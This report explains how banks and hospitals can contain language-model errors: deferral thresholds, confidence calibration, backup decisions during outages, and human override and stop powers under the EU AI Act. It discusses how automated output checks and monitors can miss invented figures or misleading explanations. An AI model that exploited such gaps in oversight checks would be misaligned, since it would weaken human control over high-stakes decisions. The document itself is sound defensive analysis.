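The gain in accuracy is much too large to be chance, but the gates cannot account for all of it. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute the gain to taking clear-cut decisions out of the model's control. Correct decisions rose from about 127 to about 273 out of 300, an increase of 146, but the gates decided only 98 cases. Even if the model had previously got all 98 wrong and the gates got them all right, 48 of the extra correct decisions would still have to come from cases the model decided. The other controls may have helped there.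 The researchers switched off the controls one at a time but did not report accuracy for those runs.

The definition of a correct decision also favours the gates, because a scoring formula set the right answers using the same risk scores, flags and completeness scores that the gates use. The results show that code applied numerical thresholds more reliably than Llama 3.1 did, but not that the thresholds would lead to good decisions about real customers. A newer model might also follow a written policy much better, in which case fixed rules would add less. The researchers limit their findings to one family of models and artificial cases.

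Two of their stress tests show where fixed rules are weak. In one, most risk scores lay close to a threshold. The gates decided 53% of cases, but overall accuracy fell to 63.6% and a quarter of the deferrals were vacuous. In the other, the researchers removed information from the files, and accuracy fell to 38.8%, only slightly better than the 33.1% with the prompt alone. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the researchers had fixed the correct answers before they removed the information. A system that deferred an incomplete file was marked wrong whenever the complete file would have justified approval, even though a bank might well prefer the deferral.

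The gates also did not make the model's remaining decisions more stable. The researchers reordered the fields of each case and softened the wording without changing the numbers. The gates used only the numbers, so their decisions stayed the same, but the model's decisions changed in about 39% of the cases left to it.

### When to hand over an uncertain case

Fixed rules work when the warning sign is a number or a flag. For other cases, an institution can set a limit on the model's uncertainty. The PIC/S draft Annex 22 suggests this for the simpler models it would allow, which might mark a case "undecided" when their confidence is very low. Bechmann and Albrechtsen include such a threshold in their layers of safeguards for language models but do not say where to set it.

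C. K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970. Let p be the chance that the model is right about a case and L the loss if an error gets through. If the institution keeps the model's answer, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it hands the case over, it pays c for the backup decision and still risks an error, because the backup has its own error rate, q. The expected loss is then c + qL. The institution should therefore hand the case over when

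(1 − p)L > c + qL

Dividing by L gives the threshold as a chance of error:

1 − p > c/L + q

Suppose an error on a small loan costs a bank 500 pounds, a credit officer's time costs 10 pounds per case, and the officer gets 3% of cases wrong. The bank should then hand a case to the officer when the model's chance of error is above 10/500 + 0.03, or 5%. If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong, keeping its answer costs 40 pounds on average and handing the case over costs 25, so the case should go to the officer. At a 2% chance of error, keeping the answer costs 10 pounds on average, so the bank should keep it.

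Chow's own version assigns a single loss to a hand-over, without listing the backup's errors separately. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for a choice between two categories, where an error has a loss of 1 and a hand-over has a loss of c. The system should choose a category only if that category's probability is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the probability must be above 0.8, and values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An institution therefore only needs to know whether each case's probability is above the threshold, not its precise value.

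The threshold can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of a hand-over depends on the case, and the loss from an error can vary too. If an error would cost the bank 5,000 pounds instead of 500, the threshold falls from 5% to 3.2%. If it would cost 50, the threshold rises to 23%. However serious the error, the threshold never falls below q, because the bank gains nothing by passing a case to someone more likely to get it wrong.

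The value of q should be the backup's error rate on the cases the model hands over, which are probably harder than average. If the credit officer gets 3% of all applications wrong but 15% of those handed over, the threshold rises from 5% to 17%. A case that the model has a 10% chance of getting wrong should then stay with the model. A bank that used the officer's overall error rate would hand over many cases that the officer is more likely to get wrong than the model.

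Learning-to-defer methods deal with this problem by training the hand-over rule on the past performance of both the model and the people who back it up, so that it reflects which kinds of case each tends to get right. The rule might leave applications from self-employed people with the model, even though the model is weak on them, because the officers are weaker still. To train the rule, the bank needs many past cases with known outcomes that officers decided without seeing the model's answer. It also has to retrain the rule when staff or models change. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González note that these methods optimise when to defer, whereas their own measures concern how much useful information a deferral contains.

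### Coverage and error

A lower threshold lets through fewer errors but also reduces the model's coverage, the share of cases it keeps. Suppose the bank has 1,000 loan cases and knows the model's chance of error in each. The chance is 1% in 600 cases, 4% in 200, 10% in 120 and 30% in 80. The costs and the officer's 3% error rate are the same as before.

| Cases handed over | Coverage | Model's errors released | Officer's errors | Total cost in pounds |
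|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Those with a 30% chance of error | 92% | 26 | 2.4 | 15,000 |
| Those with 10% or more | 80% | 14 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Those with 4% or more | 60% | 6 | 12 | 13,000 |

The third row has the lowest cost, as expected from the 5% threshold. The last row has fewer errors in total (18 instead of 20), but the bank would spend 2,000 pounds on extra hand-overs to avoid losses of 1,000 pounds.

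The first 80 hand-overs stop 24 of the model's errors, or nearly one for every three cases. The last 200 stop only eight, or one in 25. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns as a general result of Chow's. At any threshold, further hand-overs remove the model's errors at a rate equal to the threshold, so at 4% it takes 25 more hand-overs to remove one error.

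A supplier can make almost any model look accurate by having it keep only the easiest cases. In the last row, the error rate is 1% for the cases the model keeps, compared with 5% for all 1,000 cases. The error rate for the kept cases therefore means little unless the supplier also states the coverage and how the backup performed on the rest.

### Estimating the chance of error

The bank in this example knew the model's chance of error in every case, but in practice it would have to estimate it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed full knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far from the true values. If a model has a 15% chance of being wrong but the bank's estimate is 2%, the bank leaves the case with the model at an expected loss of 75 pounds, although handing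 it over would have cost 25.

To be useful, a confidence score should be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. It should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an institution finds in testing that answers with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, it can adjust its threshold to compensate. But no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if both get the same scores.

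A model that chooses between categories gives each one a probability, which the institution can use as a confidence score. Confidence in generated text is harder to score because the model assigns probabilities to tokens. "Take one tablet daily" and "take a tablet every day" give the same instruction, but the probability of that instruction is divided between the two wordings. A correct sentence can also have a low probability because its wording is unusual.

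A simple alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models this way on multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower scores are better. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so an institution that hands over cases below a fixed confidence threshold would hand over some needlessly.

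These results are encouraging, but they come from a small set of questions and a comparison with one person. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the question in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a score was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Guessing an author's age is far from what banks and hospitals do, but the study shows that a model's good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

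The same paper cites the training method as a possible cause. Models that learn by imitating example answers tend to be fairly well calibrated, but later training that rewards preferred answers tends to make them overconfident.

Confidence scores can also be useful when they are badly inflated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, then give each a probability of success. The probabilities were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. The selection probably added to the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will pick many whose chances it has overestimated. A bank could not put scores like these straight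 into Chow's rule, but it could use them to decide which cases an officer should see first.

Another way to estimate confidence is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a refined form of this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) generated five answers to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. It then calculated

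SE = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If all five answers agree, the entropy is 0. If four say one tablet a day, in whatever words, and the fifth says two, it is about 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If all five differ, it is about 1.61.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, semantic entropy barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently. Semantic entropy may do better on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA targets this sort of error.

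Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did much better in the same tests, with equivalent figures of 77% to 92%. But a hospital that uses its model through a supplier's online service usually cannot access that activity.

Conformal methods can use any of these scores to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a drug manufacturer has a model that sorts complaints into categories, and 99 past complaints with known correct categories. For each past complaint, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct category, so a high result means the model did badly. It ranks the results from lowest to highest and takes the 95th as its cut-off. For a new complaint, it does the same calculation for every category and keeps the categories with results at or below the cut-off. If the new complaints resemble the old ones, the remaining categories will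 include the correct one at least 95% of the time. The manufacturer can accept the model's answer when exactly one category remains and otherwise hand the complaint over.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will rule out fewer categories, so more complaints will be handed over. But the 95% applies to all complaints, including those handed over. If 60% of complaints end up with a single category and all the misses fall among them, about one in twelve of the accepted answers will be wrong. The guarantee would no longer apply if a new product brought complaints unlike the past ones. Letters are harder to cover because the institution would need a score for every reply or every statement in it, and staff would have to mark many old replies or statements as right or wrong.

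### Errors made with high confidence

Models make some errors with high confidence, whichever measure of confidence an institution uses. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions where the model had the necessary knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. These are not shares of all errors, because they exclude errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Changing the threshold did not eliminate the high-certainty errors. Many correct answers had low certainty, so a strict threshold would also take many correct answers away from the model.

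This limits what hand-overs can achieve. Suppose 20 of the model's 50 errors in the loan example had the highest confidence score. To catch them, the bank would have to hand over every case with that score, including the correct ones, and would have little use left for the model. With any practical threshold, at least 40% of the errors would get past this safeguard.

Asking a model the same question in different words catches some errors but not others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model corrects it when the question is reworded, and a "confabulation" if it recurs whatever the wording. A hospital that asked about a dose in five different ways would have a good chance of exposing a semantic illusion, because the answers would disagree. A confabulation would produce five wrong answers, and if they were all the same, the agreement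 would look like confidence.

Comparing the answers of different models does not fully solve the problem either, because models share many errors. In *Battle of the Bots*, Borgonovo, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) tested 15 systems on 126 multiple-choice questions about bone and joint infections. The best scored 94%, but all 15 got the same two questions wrong. On another question, only one system gave the guideline's answer, that smoking is a risk factor for infection after a fracture. Most of the others chose better-known risks such as diabetes or kidney disease. The guideline's evidence on smoking was weak, so this error is mild, but a patient's treatment may well depend on another rule that is just as easy to overlook.

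A fixed rule can stop some confident errors because it does not depend on the model's confidence. The Santander gate, for example, would defer a case with an incomplete file no matter how confident the model was. When no rule covers a confident error, the institution has to rely on its automated checks and reviewers.

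## What takes over: backup decisions

When a fixed rule, a confidence threshold or an automated check takes a case away from the model, the patient or applicant still needs an answer. The backup decision provides it, and its errors affect people as directly as the model's would. The choice of backup depends on why the model's answer is unavailable, because a backup that works for one missing answer may be useless when 2,000 are missing.

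### Why the model's answer is missing

| Trigger | Cases affected | Usual length | What the next decision-maker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or timeout | Every case that arrives in the meantime | Minutes or hours | The file but no draft |
| Blocked output | One at a time | Until someone deals with the case | The file, a rejected draft and the reason for the rejection |
| Hand-over for uncertainty | One at a time, often a hard one | Until someone deals with the case | The file, a draft and a confidence score |
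| Withdrawal of the model | Every new case, and possibly past ones | Days, weeks or permanently | The file, and doubts about earlier drafts |

The credit officer in the earlier loan example got 3% of all applications wrong but 15% of the uncertain ones. During an outage, the officer gets both easy and hard cases, so the error rate should be closer to 3%, provided there is time to do the work properly.

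The institution has to choose a timeout, which is how long its software waits before treating a request as failed. If the timeout is too short, the software discards sound answers that arrive slowly, and if it is too long, users such as nurses wait at a blank screen.

A supplier, a government or the institution itself can withdraw a model. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq lists backup systems and kill switches, which stop a system outright, among the safeguards that financial firms reported in a 2025 survey. A kill switch is of little use without a backup. A bank with nothing to put in the model's place causes its own outage by stopping it, so the bank will be slow to do so even when the model is making mistakes.

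### Two interruptions in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to bar foreign nationals immediately but had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

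Few regulated institutions can have depended on a three-day-old model, so the suspension was a mild test of their backup plans. But it showed that a model can become unavailable without notice for reasons unrelated to its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises companies to examine how far such models are built into their tools and what they would need to keep operating without them.

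On 3 September, three suppliers had overlapping faults. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and xAI's Grok models failed at 13:30. OpenAI's trouble began at about 14:43 with a routing error, which the company fixed at about 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic and xAI still had faults then, so all three services were impaired at once for about half an hour. A bank that used one of them as its main supplier and another as its backup might have been unable to use either.

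Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to the unnamed companies that rent computing capacity from it. Anthropic rents capacity from xAI, so the two suppliers may depend on the same data centre, but Anthropic described its own fault only as an infrastructure issue. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory that people locked out of Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, although OpenAI gave only the routing error as the cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause customers cannot judge how likely such a failure is to recur.

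### Five kinds of backup

A person can deal with almost any case if they have the authority to decide, enough time, and the whole file, not just the model's summary of it. Time is the first of these to run short in an outage.

A fixed template or rule needs only a few reliable pieces of data and gives an answer at once. For example, the hospital's standard reply tells a patient to change nothing until a nurse phones, but this would be wrong for a patient who is already bleeding heavily. Because the software sends the same words every time, a mistake in the template affects every case that triggers it.

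Another model can handle the full volume. An earlier version from the same supplier helps if the new version misbehaves or becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did, but not if the supplier's whole service goes down. A model from a different supplier also protects against that outage but requires much more preparation.

Postponing a decision works for a loan application that can wait until Tuesday, but not for a question about a tooth extraction on Monday. A postponed decision needs a deadline, someone responsible for the queue, and a message telling the applicant when to expect an answer.

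The last kind is a preset outcome, which the software applies when nobody has decided a case in time. It might decline every loan, release every payment or hold every batch of a drug.

### Automatic refusal and automatic approval

Whoever presets an outcome decides all the cases in advance without seeing any of them, and that choice determines who is harmed, even though it can look as if no one has made a decision.

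Suppose a bank's model is down and 1,000 small loan applications reach their deadline. Of the applicants, 950 would repay and 50 would default. The bank earns 200 pounds when a borrower repays and loses 5,000 when one defaults. A borrower who defaults loses 500 pounds in fees, and an applicant who is wrongly refused loses 100 by having to borrow elsewhere. Compared with deciding every case correctly, the losses in pounds are:

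| | Approve all | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 50 who cannot repay | 950 who could have repaid |
| Bank's loss | 250,000 | 190,000 |
| Applicants' loss | 25,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 275,000 | 285,000 |

A bank that counts only its own losses will choose automatic refusal, but automatic approval is slightly better if the bank also counts the applicants' losses. The figures are invented, and a higher default rate would reverse the result, but choosing any preset outcome means deciding whose losses count.

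Over time, the bank's records will also make refusal look like a better choice than it is, because they show which approved loans defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

A narrower preset does less harm. The bank could approve loans below 500 pounds and leave the rest for an officer. It could also choose whichever outcome is easier to undo. For example, it could hold a suspicious payment, because it can release the money an hour later but may never recover it from a fraudster. The delay may still leave an honest customer unable to pay the rent. The bank should record who approved the preset and tell the people affected how to get a decision from a person.

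Sometimes either backup decision can lead to harm that can't be undone. If a hospital's warning system goes silent when it fails, a patient may deteriorate unnoticed. If it instead sounds an alarm for every patient, nurses may be at the wrong bedside when a patient deteriorates.

### A bedside system with a fixed template

Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a warning system for cardiac intensive care that uses a template as its backup. Every five minutes, a set of predictive models (not language models) estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. When the risk passes a threshold, the software prompts Claude to write a three-sentence alert for the patient's record. The prompt contains the risk score and the five inputs that influenced it most. Each input has a SHAP value, which is positive if the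 input raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

Two automated checks then inspect the alert. One rejects it if it does not have exactly three sentences, refers to itself as AI or describes the patient's demographic group. The other extracts the numbers in the alert, looks for each among the values the software supplied, and calculates

grounding score = numbers traced to the input / all numbers in the text

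The software rejects an alert if its score is below 0.90. An alert with three numbers, one of them untraceable, scores 0.67 and fails. An alert with ten numbers could include one invented number and still pass, because it would score 0.90. Boulanger describes the threshold as a policy choice and has not calibrated it against human judgement.

After a rejection, the software fills in a fixed template with the risk score and the two inputs that have the largest SHAP values. It uses the same template if Claude's service is unavailable, so doctors get an alert in both cases, though it reads less smoothly.

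Boulanger tested the checks on 180 alerts generated from past patients' records. The checks accepted 173 and wrongly rejected the other seven. Four of the seven mentioned the white blood cell count, and the software misclassified "white" as the patient's race. The software rejected the other three because they referred to the next 12 hours, and 12 was missing from the list of supplied values. An earlier version had rejected an alert that repeated the patient's case code because it classified the digits as clinical measurements.

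Boulanger has corrected these faults, but the checks have yet to stop a real error. The test cannot show whether they would, because no clinician reviewed the 180 alerts to see which contained mistakes. Deliberately inserting some wrong numbers would have given at least a first estimate of how often the checks catch them.

The number check would miss many errors. It cannot detect a wrong conclusion drawn from correct figures or an unsuitable drug named without a dose. It also ignores words. In the tested version, the software that prepared the prompt mistakenly described every change in certain blood results as "rising". If a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, had been falling, the prompt would have told Claude it was rising, and the check would have passed an alert that repeated the mistake.

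The template was also flawed because it ranked the inputs by size and ignored the sign. In a worked example with invented inputs, Claude correctly attributed a risk score of 0.843 to high lactate and a fast heart rate. The template put the trend in blood pressure first, although this had lowered the score. Both checks passed the template's explanation. The template would make this mistake whenever an input that lowers the risk is among the two largest.

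The template depends on the same predictive models as Claude's alert. In 42% of the 180 cases the strongest input was a detail of the patient's record, such as the time since admission, and in another 23% it was the absence of a measurement. The software still labelled all the inputs "physiological drivers" in the prompt and the template. Switching from Claude to the template therefore protects doctors from invented numbers but not from a misleading explanation of the risk.

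### Another supplier's model

A template can report a risk score but cannot assess a business plan, so an institution with many complex cases may want a second model as a backup. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposes using public test results to rank the candidates.

Hudson's method draws on 452 benchmarks (standard tests) and 288 models. For each type of work, it compares every pair of models on every relevant benchmark that both have taken. The model with the higher score gains rating points and the other loses them, and an unexpected result moves the ratings further. Each benchmark's influence depends on its weight:

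weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination measures how far apart the best models' scores are, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency reflects how new those models are. All three run from 0 to 1. The method then rescales the ratings so that an average model gets 50 and ten points equal one standard deviation. It averages these ratings to score each model in 38 areas of banking, except those without relevant benchmarks.

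To choose a backup, the bank looks up the area where it uses its current model and finds the highest-rated model from a different supplier. It then decides whether the gap between the two ratings is acceptable. Switching to a substitute rated two points lower would reduce performance much less than switching to one rated ten points lower. If no other supplier has an adequate model for several important tasks, the bank knows that it depends on a single company for those tasks.

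The ratings are too rough to distinguish models that are rated closely. Hudson reports that an established model's rating typically shifts by less than two points when new data arrive, so a two-point gap is barely larger than the usual shift. A win by 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a win by 20. Some scores come from the suppliers, and Hudson did not verify them.

The weights create a further problem for regulated work. A test with a discrimination of 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.054 if its coverage is 0.2 and its recency is 0.3. Few models have taken specialist compliance tests, so the compliance ratings rely heavily on tests of general reasoning and do not show whether a model knows a particular country's rules. Hudson reports no trial of an actual switch and says any substitute needs its own operational, security, legal and risk review.

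That review has to cover the whole system, because staff wrote the prompt for the original model, set the hand-over threshold using its confidence scores and adjusted the automated checks to its usual wording. If the substitute is more confident, it will hand over too few of its errors at the old threshold. Boulanger found a similar problem when testing the bedside risk models on patients from later years at the same hospital. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities were less accurate until Boulanger recalibrated them.

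A substitute may also repeat the first model's errors, since leading models share many of them. This matters little during an outage, when the bank would have had those errors anyway, but much more after a check has blocked a wrong draft or the bank has withdrawn a model for a systematic mistake. If the bank already uses the second supplier's model to judge drafts, that model will be judging its own work once it starts writing them, unless the bank has a third model to do the judging.

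Suppliers can switch models as well. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a stricter safety check that sends blocked requests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic acknowledges that the check flags more harmless requests during routine programming work. A bank that has validated only Fable 5 could receive answers from a model it has not tested. The bank would need to record which model produced each answer and validate both models.

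If a leading supplier fails, many institutions may turn to the same substitute at once, and the remaining suppliers may not have the capacity to serve them all. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). A bank can reserve capacity by contract or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Open-weight models look more practical than they used to. In the two types of work Hudson tracked over time, the best of them had closed much of the gap with the best proprietary models by June 2026. But a bank that kept one as a backup would have to pay for equipment that stands idle most of the year.

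### Ten times the work for the same reviewers

Without a substitute model, people decide the cases that the model hands over. Suppose an institution receives 2,000 cases a day and its model normally hands over 10% of them, or 200. If each of its five reviewers takes ten minutes per case, each can handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day, for a total capacity of 240.

This leaves less spare capacity than it seems to. If one reviewer is ill, capacity falls to 192 and a backlog grows. A backlog also grows if the hand-over rate rises above 12%, perhaps because someone has tightened a threshold.

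If the model is down for a whole day, all 2,000 cases go to the reviewers, who finish 240 that day and leave 1,760. Once the model is back, the reviewers can take only 40 extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog by hand takes 44 working days. Even at twice their normal speed, they would need more than five days. If the remaining cases can wait for the model, it will pass only about 176 of them to the reviewers, who will catch up in four and a half days.

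In practice, the backlog would probably be worse, because reviewers work more slowly without a draft. At 15 minutes a case, the five reviewers could handle 160 cases a day, so a one-day outage would create twelve and a half days' work. To finish all 2,000 cases that day, they could spend only 72 seconds on each. Even a three-hour outage, about as long as the September faults at Anthropic and xAI, would bring 750 cases, and they could handle only 90 of them.

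The institution therefore has to sort the cases by how soon waiting would cause harm. Sorting 2,000 messages by hand would take the five reviewers almost seven hours, even at one minute per message. Fixed rules can sort them immediately if the application or enquiry form asks for the right facts, such as the date of a patient's procedure. If 150 cases cannot wait, the reviewers can finish them in five hours while everyone else gets a message saying when to expect a response. But the sorting must work without the language model. If the hospital relies on the model to extract the date from the patient's message, it loses both the sorting and the drafts when the model is unavailable.

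Reviewers also need to know how to do the work without the model. In normal operation they see one case in ten, often with a draft attached. Someone hired after the model was introduced may never have assessed an ordinary application from the original documents. The Mondaq commentary cites a survey of 312 leaders in financial services, about 60% of whom were concerned that over-reliance on AI could hinder the development of employees' judgement. The survey did not measure whether employees had actually lost skills.

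Regular practice would prepare staff to work without the model. The institution could give each reviewer four ordinary cases a day without drafts, which would use about half of the spare capacity and let it measure the backup's current error rate. It should also schedule a few hours with the model switched off, to check whether staff can open the files they need and whether the sorting rules work. Staff also need to rehearse the return to normal, because otherwise an applicant may get one decision from an officer and a different one from the restarted model.

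In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to have continuity plans for their computer systems. All but the smallest firms must test these plans at least once a year. DORA also requires an exit strategy for any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function, which can include a language model bought from a supplier.

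Supervisors have recently focused on AI-enabled attacks. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that on 7 July 2026 the European Central Bank gave euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans against such attacks and urged them to strengthen crisis management and recovery. The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve were less prescriptive. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) adds that the ECB's letter went only to the largest banks, but that similar requirements are likely for smaller ones.

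The letter does not cover a bank losing its own AI model, but much of the same preparation would help. The European Systemic Risk Board warned on the same day that incidents could spread quickly through technology suppliers that many banks share. DORA sets no maximum error rate for backup decisions and no limit on cases per reviewer, so each bank has to set its own.

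## How people override the system

A person who thinks the model's answer is wrong needs a way to override it. An override can correct an error that every earlier safeguard missed, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Institutions usually count their overrides, but the count does not show which of these happened more often.

### Four forms of override

A reviewer can edit or reject a draft before release. Staff can also reverse a decision after it takes effect or stop the system altogether. The person affected by a decision can challenge it.

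| Form | Who acts | What they need to see | Time available | What the log should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or rejecting a draft | The reviewer, such as a nurse or credit officer | The draft, the original file and any flags from automated checks | Minutes or hours, until the text is due | Both versions, the reviewer's name and the reason |
| Reversing a decision | Staff with authority to reopen cases | The decision, its basis and what has happened since | Until the harm becomes permanent | Both decisions, the dates and everyone told of the change |
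| Stopping the system | A duty manager who needs nobody's permission | Patterns across many cases | Minutes | The time, the reason, the unfinished cases and who allowed the restart |
| Challenging a decision | The person affected, or someone acting for them | The reasons, the model's part in the decision and how to object | A deadline set by law or by the institution | The objection, who considered it and the outcome |

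Keeping both the original draft and the edited version lets the institution see what the reviewer changed. Researchers commonly measure the change with edit distance, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In its simplest form, edit distance is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It measures the size of a change but not its importance. For example, correcting a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams takes one character, while making a greeting friendlier may take thirty.

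An edit can also miss other copies of the same mistake. If the model put the wrong dose in both the letter and a summary for the patient's file, a nurse who corrects only the letter leaves the wrong dose in the file.

This problem is worse once a decision has taken effect. Suppose a bank reverses a refusal that relied on an invented bankruptcy. The bankruptcy may still be in the customer's file, in a fraud database and in the records of a credit agency. If the bank's document store keeps the old summary, the software may supply it to the model when the customer next applies. The bank therefore needs a record of where each output went. Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that correct personal data to tell everyone they disclosed it to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

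Deciding whether to stop a system requires looking across many cases, because a reviewer who reads one draft at a time may not notice the same mistake appearing in hundreds of letters. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose a design for generated medication instructions in which reviewers handle individual cases, while supervisors track the number of alerts and hand-overs and look for repeated overrides of the same kind. The design has not yet had a user study.

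Whoever stops the system also has to know what it will leave unfinished. If an AI agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, switching it off leaves the customer without the money. The software should complete such a transaction or undo it before it stops.

A challenge can bring in information that nobody at the institution has. The loan applicant knows that she has never been bankrupt, but she can only say so if the bank tells her that it refused the loan because of a bankruptcy. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants and explain why when they refuse credit. According to Mondaq, this applies however sophisticated the lender's technology is. Whoever reviews the challenge should have the original documents, not just the model's summary, and the power to change the result.

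### Making it practical to disagree

Staff can have all the powers in the table and still rarely use them. BCG, a consultancy, describes workplaces where everyone assumes the system is right and reviewers who disagree must justify their decision through tedious administrative steps.

Suppose a reviewer has a target of 48 drafts in an eight-hour day. Accepting a draft takes one click, but rejecting it means filling in a five-minute form. Ten rejections would take 50 minutes, enough time to review five drafts, so a tired reviewer has a reason to accept doubtful drafts.

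Designers can equalise the effort of accepting and rejecting a draft by making acceptance slower or rejection faster. If 950 of 1,000 drafts are sound, adding 20 seconds to each acceptance would take more than five hours of staff time. Shortening the rejection form would take less time. Easier rejection will probably increase mistaken overrides as well as justified ones, so the institution should check the results instead of assuming that more disagreement is better.

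Reason codes let reviewers quickly record why they changed something. A hospital might offer "wrong fact", "missing information", "does not fit this patient" and "style", with space for a comment. Without these codes, staff reading the log cannot distinguish a nurse who corrected a dangerous dose from one who disliked the tone. Jerry and colleagues link each reviewer's reason to the specific requirement the text failed to meet, so that staff can use this information to revise prompts, rules and thresholds. But if reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree, the codes add to the effort of disagreeing. Busy staff may also pick the first code on the list.

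Requiring a second signature for a choice slows that choice down. If a credit officer needs a manager's signature to reject the model's recommendation, the rule guards against careless overrides. Requiring the signature to accept a recommended refusal instead protects the applicant from the model's mistakes and the officer's carelessness. The institution should require the extra signature for the action that would do more harm if wrong. The second signature is a weaker check if the manager sees the officer's decision first, because the manager may simply approve it without examining the case afresh.

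Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the model without being penalized. BCG points out that companies often buy generative AI to save time and then hold managers to efficiency targets, so staff rush their reviews for fear of slowing things down. It recommends including review time in the business case. A bank should also avoid scoring its officers on how often they agree with the model, since an officer can get a perfect score by accepting every output without reading it. The bank can still hold officers accountable for careless overrides by examining a sample of each officer's acceptances and overrides and judging both by whether they were right.

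### The power to override under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's human oversight provision, as amended in July 2026. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stop the system in a safe state.

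When a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, the Act bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to examine every output, and it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

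The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the institution has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, while banks keep them under the rules for financial records. Six months is short for reversing decisions, because a person refused a benefit in January might not find out why until September, when the logs may already have been deleted.

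*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says an organisation chart would not prove that this oversight exists. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer, the trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in regulated products.

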